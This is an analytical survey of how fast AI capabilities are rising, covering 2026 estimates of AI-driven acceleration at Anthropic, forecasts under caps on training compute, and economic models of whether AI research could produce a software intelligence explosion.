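Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger number. In one of the company's tests, Claude has to make model-training code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. This shows that Claude became much better at optimising code, but not that Anthropic's own training became 52 times as efficient. Faster code doesn't by itself make the trained model more capable. The test also leaves far more room for improvement than a frontier training run, where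 a developer at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5× without cutting operations or precision.

### Reports of faster progress in 2026

In a 12 September 2026 essay, Amodei claimed that AI progress had become much faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. That month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

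Both statements can be true, because progress can speed up a great deal without becoming twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5× or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September.

Two months later, METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that they used Anthropic's version of the ECI and found that capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

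METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but with little confidence. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Employees using the best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, and they are clearly a poor guide to how fast the models improve.

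The true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3× to 3×, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

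Anthropic's policy now sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

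If METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress has sped up 1.9× is right, the company's fixed-compute gain has risen by more than that. Suppose that better methods and data supplied 54% of its earlier progress, as they did for frontier models in general, and that compute growth still adds as much each year as before. Then all of the extra progress comes from methods and data. Their contribution has risen from 0.54 to 1.44 times the old total, or about 2.7-fold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the overall speedup gives a range of 1.9 to 4.3 for this increase. Part of the increase may come from longer answers, and Anthropic achieved it while running large numbers of AI assistants, which also need chips.

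## Forecasts if training compute stops growing

If compute for final training runs stops growing, how much of the fixed-compute gain continues will depend on whether compute for experiments and for serving users stops growing too.

### Which compute stops growing

If governments capped the final training run but let developers keep buying chips, most research compute would be unaffected. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of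 spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

A cap of this kind would not free much compute for research either. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research and development compute, a tenth of it on final runs, and then quadruples the budget. Without a cap, it would spend $2 billion on final runs and $18 billion on everything else. With final runs held at $0.5 billion, it would spend $19.5 billion on everything else, only 8% more.

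If all compute is frozen, experiments compete with serving users for a fixed supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving its products. If the compute needed to serve users doubled during a freeze, little or nothing would be left for research. OpenAI would presumably raise prices or find ways to serve its models with less compute before that happened, but its compute for experiments could still easily shrink.

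Compute could also keep growing, but more slowly, as it would even if spending on chips stayed flat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the world kept adding as much compute each year as it did in 2025, the stock would grow 1.67× in 2026 and 1.4× in 2027, and somewhat faster if chips kept improving.

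The estimate of 0.3 capability units a year, from the statistical fit to released models, best describes a case where final training runs are capped but experiment compute keeps growing. Experiment compute grew fast during the years the estimate covers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Research and development got more than half of it in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the compute available for experiments grew almost as fast as the total. There is no comparable historical period in which compute for both training runs and experiments stopped growing.

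### Two years under a cap

The ECI frontier stood at about 167 points in September 2026, though scores differ by a point or so between editions of the index. The following projection simply adds a fixed-compute gain to that score each year. The central gain is 7 points, and the low and high gains are about 2 and 12 points, which correspond to the range of 0.1 to 0.5 capability units a year that Ho and colleagues give.

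| Assumption | Points a year | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, low end of the range | 2 | 169 | 172 |
| Cap, central estimate | 7 | 174 | 181 |
| Cap, high end of the range | 12 | 179 | 191 |
| No cap, recent trend continues | 14 | 181 | 195 |

On the central estimate, two years under a cap on training compute would bring a little over half the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best models would reach 195 points in four years instead of two.

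This illustrative projection assumes that training runs are capped at about the size of those behind today's best models, so nobody has to train a smaller model than before. It also assumes that spending on experiments, data and longer answers keeps growing as it did, and that little of the past gain was a one-time benefit from methods that scale better, since that benefit stops growing when training runs do. The projection ignores any speedup from AI systems that do research themselves.

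The 7 points a year are also an average over models released since 2023, while the 14 points a year describe the faster period since the first reasoning models. Without compute growth, the recent trend would be 8 points a year if training compute has been growing 4.5× a year, or 12 if it has been growing 1.55×. Those rates give 183 to 191 points in September 2028. Benchmark training and longer answers probably inflate the recent trend, so the top of that range is hard to rely on, but the central estimate of 181 looks a little low.

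### The same gain in time horizons

Ho and colleagues also relate their capability scale to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that have both measurements and kept the others to check it. The result is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

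Only the 3.69 matters for growth. If C rises by 0.3 units a year, the time horizon grows by exp(3.69 × 0.3), or about 3× a year. The doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.3) ≈ 7.5 months.

At the full frontier rate of 0.55 units a year, the time horizon grows 7.6× a year and doubles every 4.1 months. (Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text, but the calculation in their footnote gives about 4.) The range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year corresponds to doubling times from 22 months down to 4.5 months.

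Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in task length within two years. If a model can complete eight-hour tasks, two years of progress at fixed training compute would raise that to about 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Two years at the full rate would raise it to about 460 hours, or close to three months of work.

These figures depend on all the assumptions of the ECI projection, and also on the fitted line holding for longer tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted the line to models with time horizons from minutes to a few hours. Nobody knows whether it holds for tasks that take weeks, which may require skills that existing benchmarks don't test.

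### A model in which better methods need more compute

The forecasts so far assume that methods improve at the same pace whatever happens to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead makes that pace depend on compute. In its model, researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute. A compute slowdown therefore slows progress in two ways, because AI systems are trained with less compute than they otherwise would be and methods improve more slowly.

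Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A:

Y = F(AC).

The efficiency factor improves as developers spend experiment compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ, with β and λ both positive.

This is a standard equation from the economics of innovation. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, the numerator and the denominator eventually grow at the same rate, and A settles into steady growth too. Writing g for the growth rate of each quantity (the yearly rise in its logarithm),

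g_A = (λ/β) g_E.

In the long run, methods improve only as long as experiment compute keeps growing, because a constant supply of experiments yields smaller and smaller gains.

The time horizon grows at

g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A),

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, this becomes

g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g.

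Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it is, because OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. They also test this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where a single slope on logarithmic axes explains 90.6% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. That figure rises to 94.9% after they correct for some models' inefficient balance of size and data. The slope is about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

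This evidence supports only one of the model's two links, the one between training compute and time horizon. It doesn't show whether methods improve more slowly when developers run fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do, but call the assumption contestable and note that it rules out a future in which AI systems speed up research without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the case for a compute bottleneck unconvincing.

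The measurements are also rough. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons in the test from benchmark scores, and METR measured the Llama models less carefully than usual. The largest models fall a little below the line, which could mean γ shrinks as training runs grow.

### How long the delays could be

To forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume that after 2030 compute keeps growing at the 2029 to 2030 rate, and that chips keep getting cheaper at the 2018 to 2025 rate.

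A slowdown in training compute growth would delay when AI systems can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. Suppose progress runs at full speed for three years and at half speed after that. A milestone due after two years arrives on time, one due after four years arrives a year late, and one due after six years arrives three years late.

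Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows. It fits the two model families slightly better and makes the delays much longer. The delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate grows from two years to seven.

A rough calculation from Whitfill and colleagues' figures suggests that most of the projected delay comes from the assumption about experiments, which they did not test. They estimate that efficiency rose 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. At that central rate, better methods supplied a little under half of the growth in time horizons. If methods kept improving at the old pace after 2028, the milestone of month-long tasks would slip by a year or less, rather than four years.

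In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let progress depend on staff as well as on experiments, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The equation is linear in compute growth, so stopping compute growth entirely would cut the growth of time horizons by about 90%. The remaining 10% would last only as long as OpenAI's staff kept growing at that rate.

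### Where the two forecasts agree

The forecasts differ less than they first appear to. In Ho and colleagues' time-horizon formula, capability units are proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the argument about proportional growth also applies to ECI points. The table below applies both forecasts to the same starting point, in which capabilities rise 0.55 units (13 ECI points) a year, 7 of those points come from better methods and data, and all compute grows 4.5× a year. The table's values are calculated from these assumptions, and the rates in the last column apply once progress has settled at its new pace.

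| Yearly growth of the final run | Yearly growth of experiment compute | ECI points a year if methods improve at a constant pace | ECI points a year if methods depend on experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 4.5× | 13 | 13 |
| none | 4.5× | 7 | 7 |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 11 | 8 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 9 | 4 |
| none | none | 7 | 0 |

If a cap stops only the final run from growing, both forecasts give 7 points a year. For time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of γ and of algorithmic progress imply a doubling time of about 14 or 15 months at fixed training compute, compared with 7 months on the historical trend they use. Ho and colleagues' figures gave 7.5 months at fixed training compute and 4.1 months on the historical trend. Whitfill and colleagues' doubling times are longer because they start from a slower trend that goes back to 2019, but in both cases progress continues at about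 half the historical speed.

Epoch AI finds that chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so a constant budget would buy roughly the compute growth of 1.5× a year shown in the table. At that rate, progress slows by about a third in one forecast and by almost three quarters in the other. If all compute stopped growing, progress in the model would fade gradually to the zero in the last row as ideas got harder to find.

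### What would tell them apart

If compute for final training runs stops growing, the results can't show which forecast is right, because both forecasts are the same in that case. The leading models of 2024 and 2025 improved quickly with little growth in training compute, but their developers were running far more experiments.

A period in which experiment compute grows more slowly while researchers keep working as before would help show how much progress in methods depends on experiments. If growth in experiment compute fell from 4× to 2× a year, the fixed-compute gain would stay at 0.30 units a year under the assumption that methods improve at a constant pace. It would fall to about 0.15 if methods depend entirely on experiments, and to about 0.21 in the version with growing staff (calculated from Whitfill and colleagues' parameters). The largest of these gaps is 3 or 4 ECI points a year,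 so it would probably take at least two years to distinguish from noise in the scores.

Comparing developers would be quicker but less reliable. A developer whose compute grows slowly can still copy methods that others found with large experiments, so its progress would slow less than the whole industry's would in a general slowdown. AI assistants also complicate any comparison over time. If they make researchers more productive while compute growth slows, the two effects could cancel out, and the fixed-compute gain would look independent of compute when it isn't.

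AI capabilities sped up in 2024, while growth in world chip sales slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. This doesn't refute the idea that progress depends on compute growth, because OpenAI's own compute kept quadrupling through the end of 2025.

### Why compute growth may slow

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) gives the main argument for a slowdown. Nobody knows how profitable much larger AI systems will be, so investors prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and see what each step earns before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last because it requires a slower kind of construction.

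| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Time before the model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
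| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2× a year. Growth at that rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

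The slowdown would affect a company's total compute first. A developer could keep increasing the compute used in its training runs 5× a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, whereas a legal cap on final runs would leave more. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, having fewer chips for experiments would slow the improvement of training methods.

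Edelman and Ho give several reasons their forecast of a slowdown could be wrong. Companies could build data centres faster, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. They could also apply for permits before they have the money, and better forecasts of what a model will earn could persuade investors to commit earlier. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but say the effect could be half as large as they forecast.

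Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Removing a third of the growth, on a log scale, would slow it from 5× to 2.9× a year, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. At k = 0.168, that slowdown would reduce yearly progress by about 2 ECI points.

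### Whether it has slowed yet

The leading developers show no sign of a slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, both faster than the 2.2× that Edelman and Ho started from. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year.

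The wider industry is growing more slowly, with new chip sales rising 2.5× a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production. Continuing to quadruple it every year would then require the industry to more than double its annual investment each year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion.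 Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Growth in the leaders' compute therefore seems more likely to slow towards the end of the decade than in the next year or two. A slowdown would probably affect experiments as well as final training runs, so the forecast that better methods will keep adding 7 points a year could be too high.

### What a legal cap would hold back

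Governments could end the growth in training compute sooner. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a set FLOP limit. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track newly made chips. People could keep using existing models.

A cap on training compute would remove the contribution of larger training runs, which was about 6 of the 13 ECI points a year on the central estimates. It would not by itself affect the contributions of better data, better post-training and longer answers.

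The level of the cap also matters. If it is below the training compute of existing models, developers can use those models as teachers for new ones, so capabilities at the cap could rise quickly at first even without any advance at the frontier.

A government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach has a harder problem, because the compute needed for it keeps falling. For this purpose the compute efficiency gain is the right measure, including distillation and anything else that helps developers catch up. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year. The table shows how far a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to keep the same capability out of reach (arithmetic, assuming that each rate continues):

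| Compute efficiency gain a year | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If the cap fell 60× a year, after two years it would be about a hundredth of the compute that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Whether the cap is workable therefore depends on the disputed size of the efficiency gain, although that dispute makes little difference to a forecast of the best model at a fixed budget. A lower cap would also apply to more developers and require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters. Even a cap that stayed at 10^26 FLOP would soon apply to many companies. Epoch AI projected that, without a prohibition, the number of models above that level would rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030.

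Developers might also get around a cap by spreading one large training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, or by using a permitted model with far more inference compute. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make distributed training harder. If extra inference compute made permitted models dangerous, governments would also have to monitor how people use them.

For these reasons, Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require limits on research that raises general capabilities. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. Secret government programmes would be harder to check, and AI systems that could do the research would make limits on human researchers much less effective.

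## Models of AI research with all compute fixed

In the forecasts so far, people do the research. If AI systems did it instead, each better method would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which might find the next method sooner. Several groups have built economic models to work out whether this feedback could keep progress accelerating without more compute, an outcome they call a *software intelligence explosion*.

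### Why the threshold is one

How fast AI capabilities rise with all compute fixed depends mainly on the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done up to that point) doubles once. If the returns are r, doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*), so efficiency doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

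Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple example to show why 1 is the threshold. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

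| Doubling | AI researchers | If the papers needed triple each time | If they double each time | If they rise by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Long-run returns (arithmetic) | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |

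Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, since every doubling takes more papers than the last. Progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each doubling requires. In the last column, the doubling times add up to eight months, so efficiency in the example becomes infinite after that time. In reality, returns would fall as software approached the physical limits of the chips, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

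The general case takes two steps. Write S for efficiency and W for cumulative research effort. Returns of r mean that S is proportional to W^r. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, W grows at a rate proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then

r × (dW/dt)/W ∝ W^(r − 1).

As work accumulates, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the first case as potentially hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential.

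Growth can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but five doublings, a 32-fold gain, still take only about 300 days. If r is 3, each later doubling takes 37% less time, so the second to fifth take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

These figures assume that ten researchers working for a month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months. In practice, people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. For a given r, duplication leaves the threshold at 1 but makes growth speed up or slow down more gradually. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to coordinate better than people do, partly because developers can copy them and let them share databases. If so, the returns would be somewhat higher than the historical data suggest.

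### Estimates from other fields

Researchers can estimate the returns before AI does any research, by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson collect results from several fields, mostly from earlier work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
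| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is especially rough. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition is the most relevant field, because the chess, logic and linear programming results don't involve the deep learning methods behind current AI.

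Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. This range reflects their suggestion that post-training and techniques for running models faster could raise the estimates by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly raise them by another factor of two. Four of the six estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.6, so the conclusion that r is probably above 1 relies heavily on these adjustments, and the one for capabilities is a guess.

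A deeper problem is that researchers in all these fields had more and more computing power. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, the estimates attribute too much of it to researchers. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware could lower r considerably, but they see ways around the limit. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so AI researchers might learn most of what they need from small runs. They could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them earlier, and concentrate on methods that need little compute.

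The compute savings on experiments may not last, though. If frontier models keep improving, researchers may learn little about them from an experiment on a model as weak as GPT-3, and useful experiments would get larger as the models improve.

### More researchers or better ones

Eth and Davidson measure software with a single number, so in their model enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

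Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the amount of work AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Compute here means only the chips that run the AIs doing the research.

Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both increase fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others. On that assumption, if AI can do half the tasks, research output can't exceed 5.9 times what people would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labour (calculated from the model). If extra work on some tasks couldn't make up for too little on others at all, the limit would be 2 times.

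If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Total output can't exceed that of the human and AI workforces added together. If the chips can do nine times as much work as the human staff, research output stays below ten times its original level, however many tasks AI learns to do.

Tadepalli writes both conditions in terms of growth rates that researchers can estimate:

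efficiency returns = g_E / g_R > 1

capability returns = k s g_H / ((1 − σ) g_R) > 1

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_E, yearly growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5×) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| g_R, yearly growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4×) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| g_H, yearly growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 (6.9×) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, share of that growth due to better methods rather than compute | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
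| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, how far extra work on one task makes up for less on another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The growth rates are natural logarithms, with the yearly factor in brackets. The constant k sets how much the share of tasks AI can do rises as its time horizon lengthens. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that still needed people.

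The results are:

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the six inputs at random from distributions based on their ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

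Of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether a simulation accelerates. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, while knowing the other five together would remove 24%. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerate, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

### How firm the two results are

The baseline for efficiency is so close to 1 that reasonable changes in method can move it above or below 1. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. One of them, from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, includes only improvements that help equally at every scale and is 0.09. Without it, the average would be 1.08 and the efficiency returns would be 1.26.

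The measure of research effort makes an even larger difference. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, but reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would give efficiency returns of about 4.4. If research effort instead includes experiment compute, it grows by 1.15 a year and the returns fall to 0.80. The simulations cover the measure that includes experiment compute but not the sector-wide staff measure, so they probably understate how much the choice of measure matters.

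The capability result has more room for error. Returns are about 1.4 with k at the lowest value in its range, and 1.3 with σ at its lowest. They fall below 1, to about 0.5, only if both inputs are that low.

The estimate of k still deserves caution because it comes from 15 of METR's tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Real research includes projects that last months. Leaving them out probably makes long tasks look too rare and therefore k too high. At the baseline value, recent growth in time horizons would let AI automate 92% of the remaining human work every year, which seems too fast for real research.

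Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments. These limits could stop an explosion even if both conditions held, and Tadepalli describes experiment compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. On the other hand, the model gives little weight to AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, because it includes this only as greater efficiency on an existing task.

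### Ho's two corrections

In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that earlier estimates of the returns need two corrections, which push in opposite directions.

Some earlier estimates of the returns to research effort assume that training efficiency rises 3× a year, whereas Ho's best guess is 10×. If research effort grew as fast as those estimates assume, the returns must have been higher. Ho expects this to raise the estimates several-fold, but that looks too large. Returns are measured in doublings of efficiency, and a 10× gain contains only 2.1 times as many doublings as a 3× gain.

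Ho's other correction lowers the estimated returns to research. Part of the measured efficiency gain comes from scale-dependent methods and would stop if training compute were fixed. Existing models attribute that part to research, so they overestimate what more research could achieve.

The table shows how far these two corrections can move the result. It divides different efficiency gains by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth (arithmetic).

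| Assumed efficiency gain | Gain a year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Only improvements that help equally at every scale, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1× | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| The usual estimate for language models | 3× | 1.3 |
| Main estimate of Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.1 |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2.7 |

The top row is too pessimistic for current research because it leaves out post-training and ends before the first reasoning models. Ho also says the second correction may apply less to better data, and that AI researchers might drive an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

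Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before his survey, but he doesn't rule it out. He suspects that large improvements at fixed training compute are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. He gives about a 15% chance that automating research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

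A fixed supply of experiment compute might prevent an intelligence explosion even if fixed training compute didn't. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using a model in which research needs both labour (from people or AI) and experiment compute.

The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a developer raises its compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case, which the table restates in terms of the returns r:

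| Elasticity | What fixed research compute does | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Enough labour can make up for it | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Extra labour helps, but less and less | r × labour's share of research spending > 1 |
| Below 1 | It limits output, however much labour there is | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

If the last condition held, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to make progress accelerate without limit. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

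Even the middle case's condition is hard to meet. Tadepalli, using a calculation from Ho and Whitfill, puts compute at about two-thirds of research spending and labour at one-third, so the returns would have to exceed 3. With research effort growing by 1.15 a year, the figure that includes experiment compute, even Ho's guess of a 10× efficiency gain gives returns of only 2.0.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this shift, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

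They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive as training runs grew, even though each operation became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

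The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the second version, because it means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Once the regression controls for training compute, research compute drops out, and the estimate reflects only how the number of employees changed with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

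The higher estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but whether labour can make up for fixed compute depends on which side of the threshold the estimate falls.

### Why efficiency and capability gains are not interchangeable

These models use different measures of progress:

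| Model | What improves | Which compute can hold research back |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | One measure of software, based mostly on efficiency data | None in the formula; they discuss experiments and training time separately |
| Whitfill and Wu | The number of AI researchers that the chips can run | Research compute |
| Tadepalli | The share of tasks AI can do, and the work it does per unit of compute | Compute for running AI researchers |

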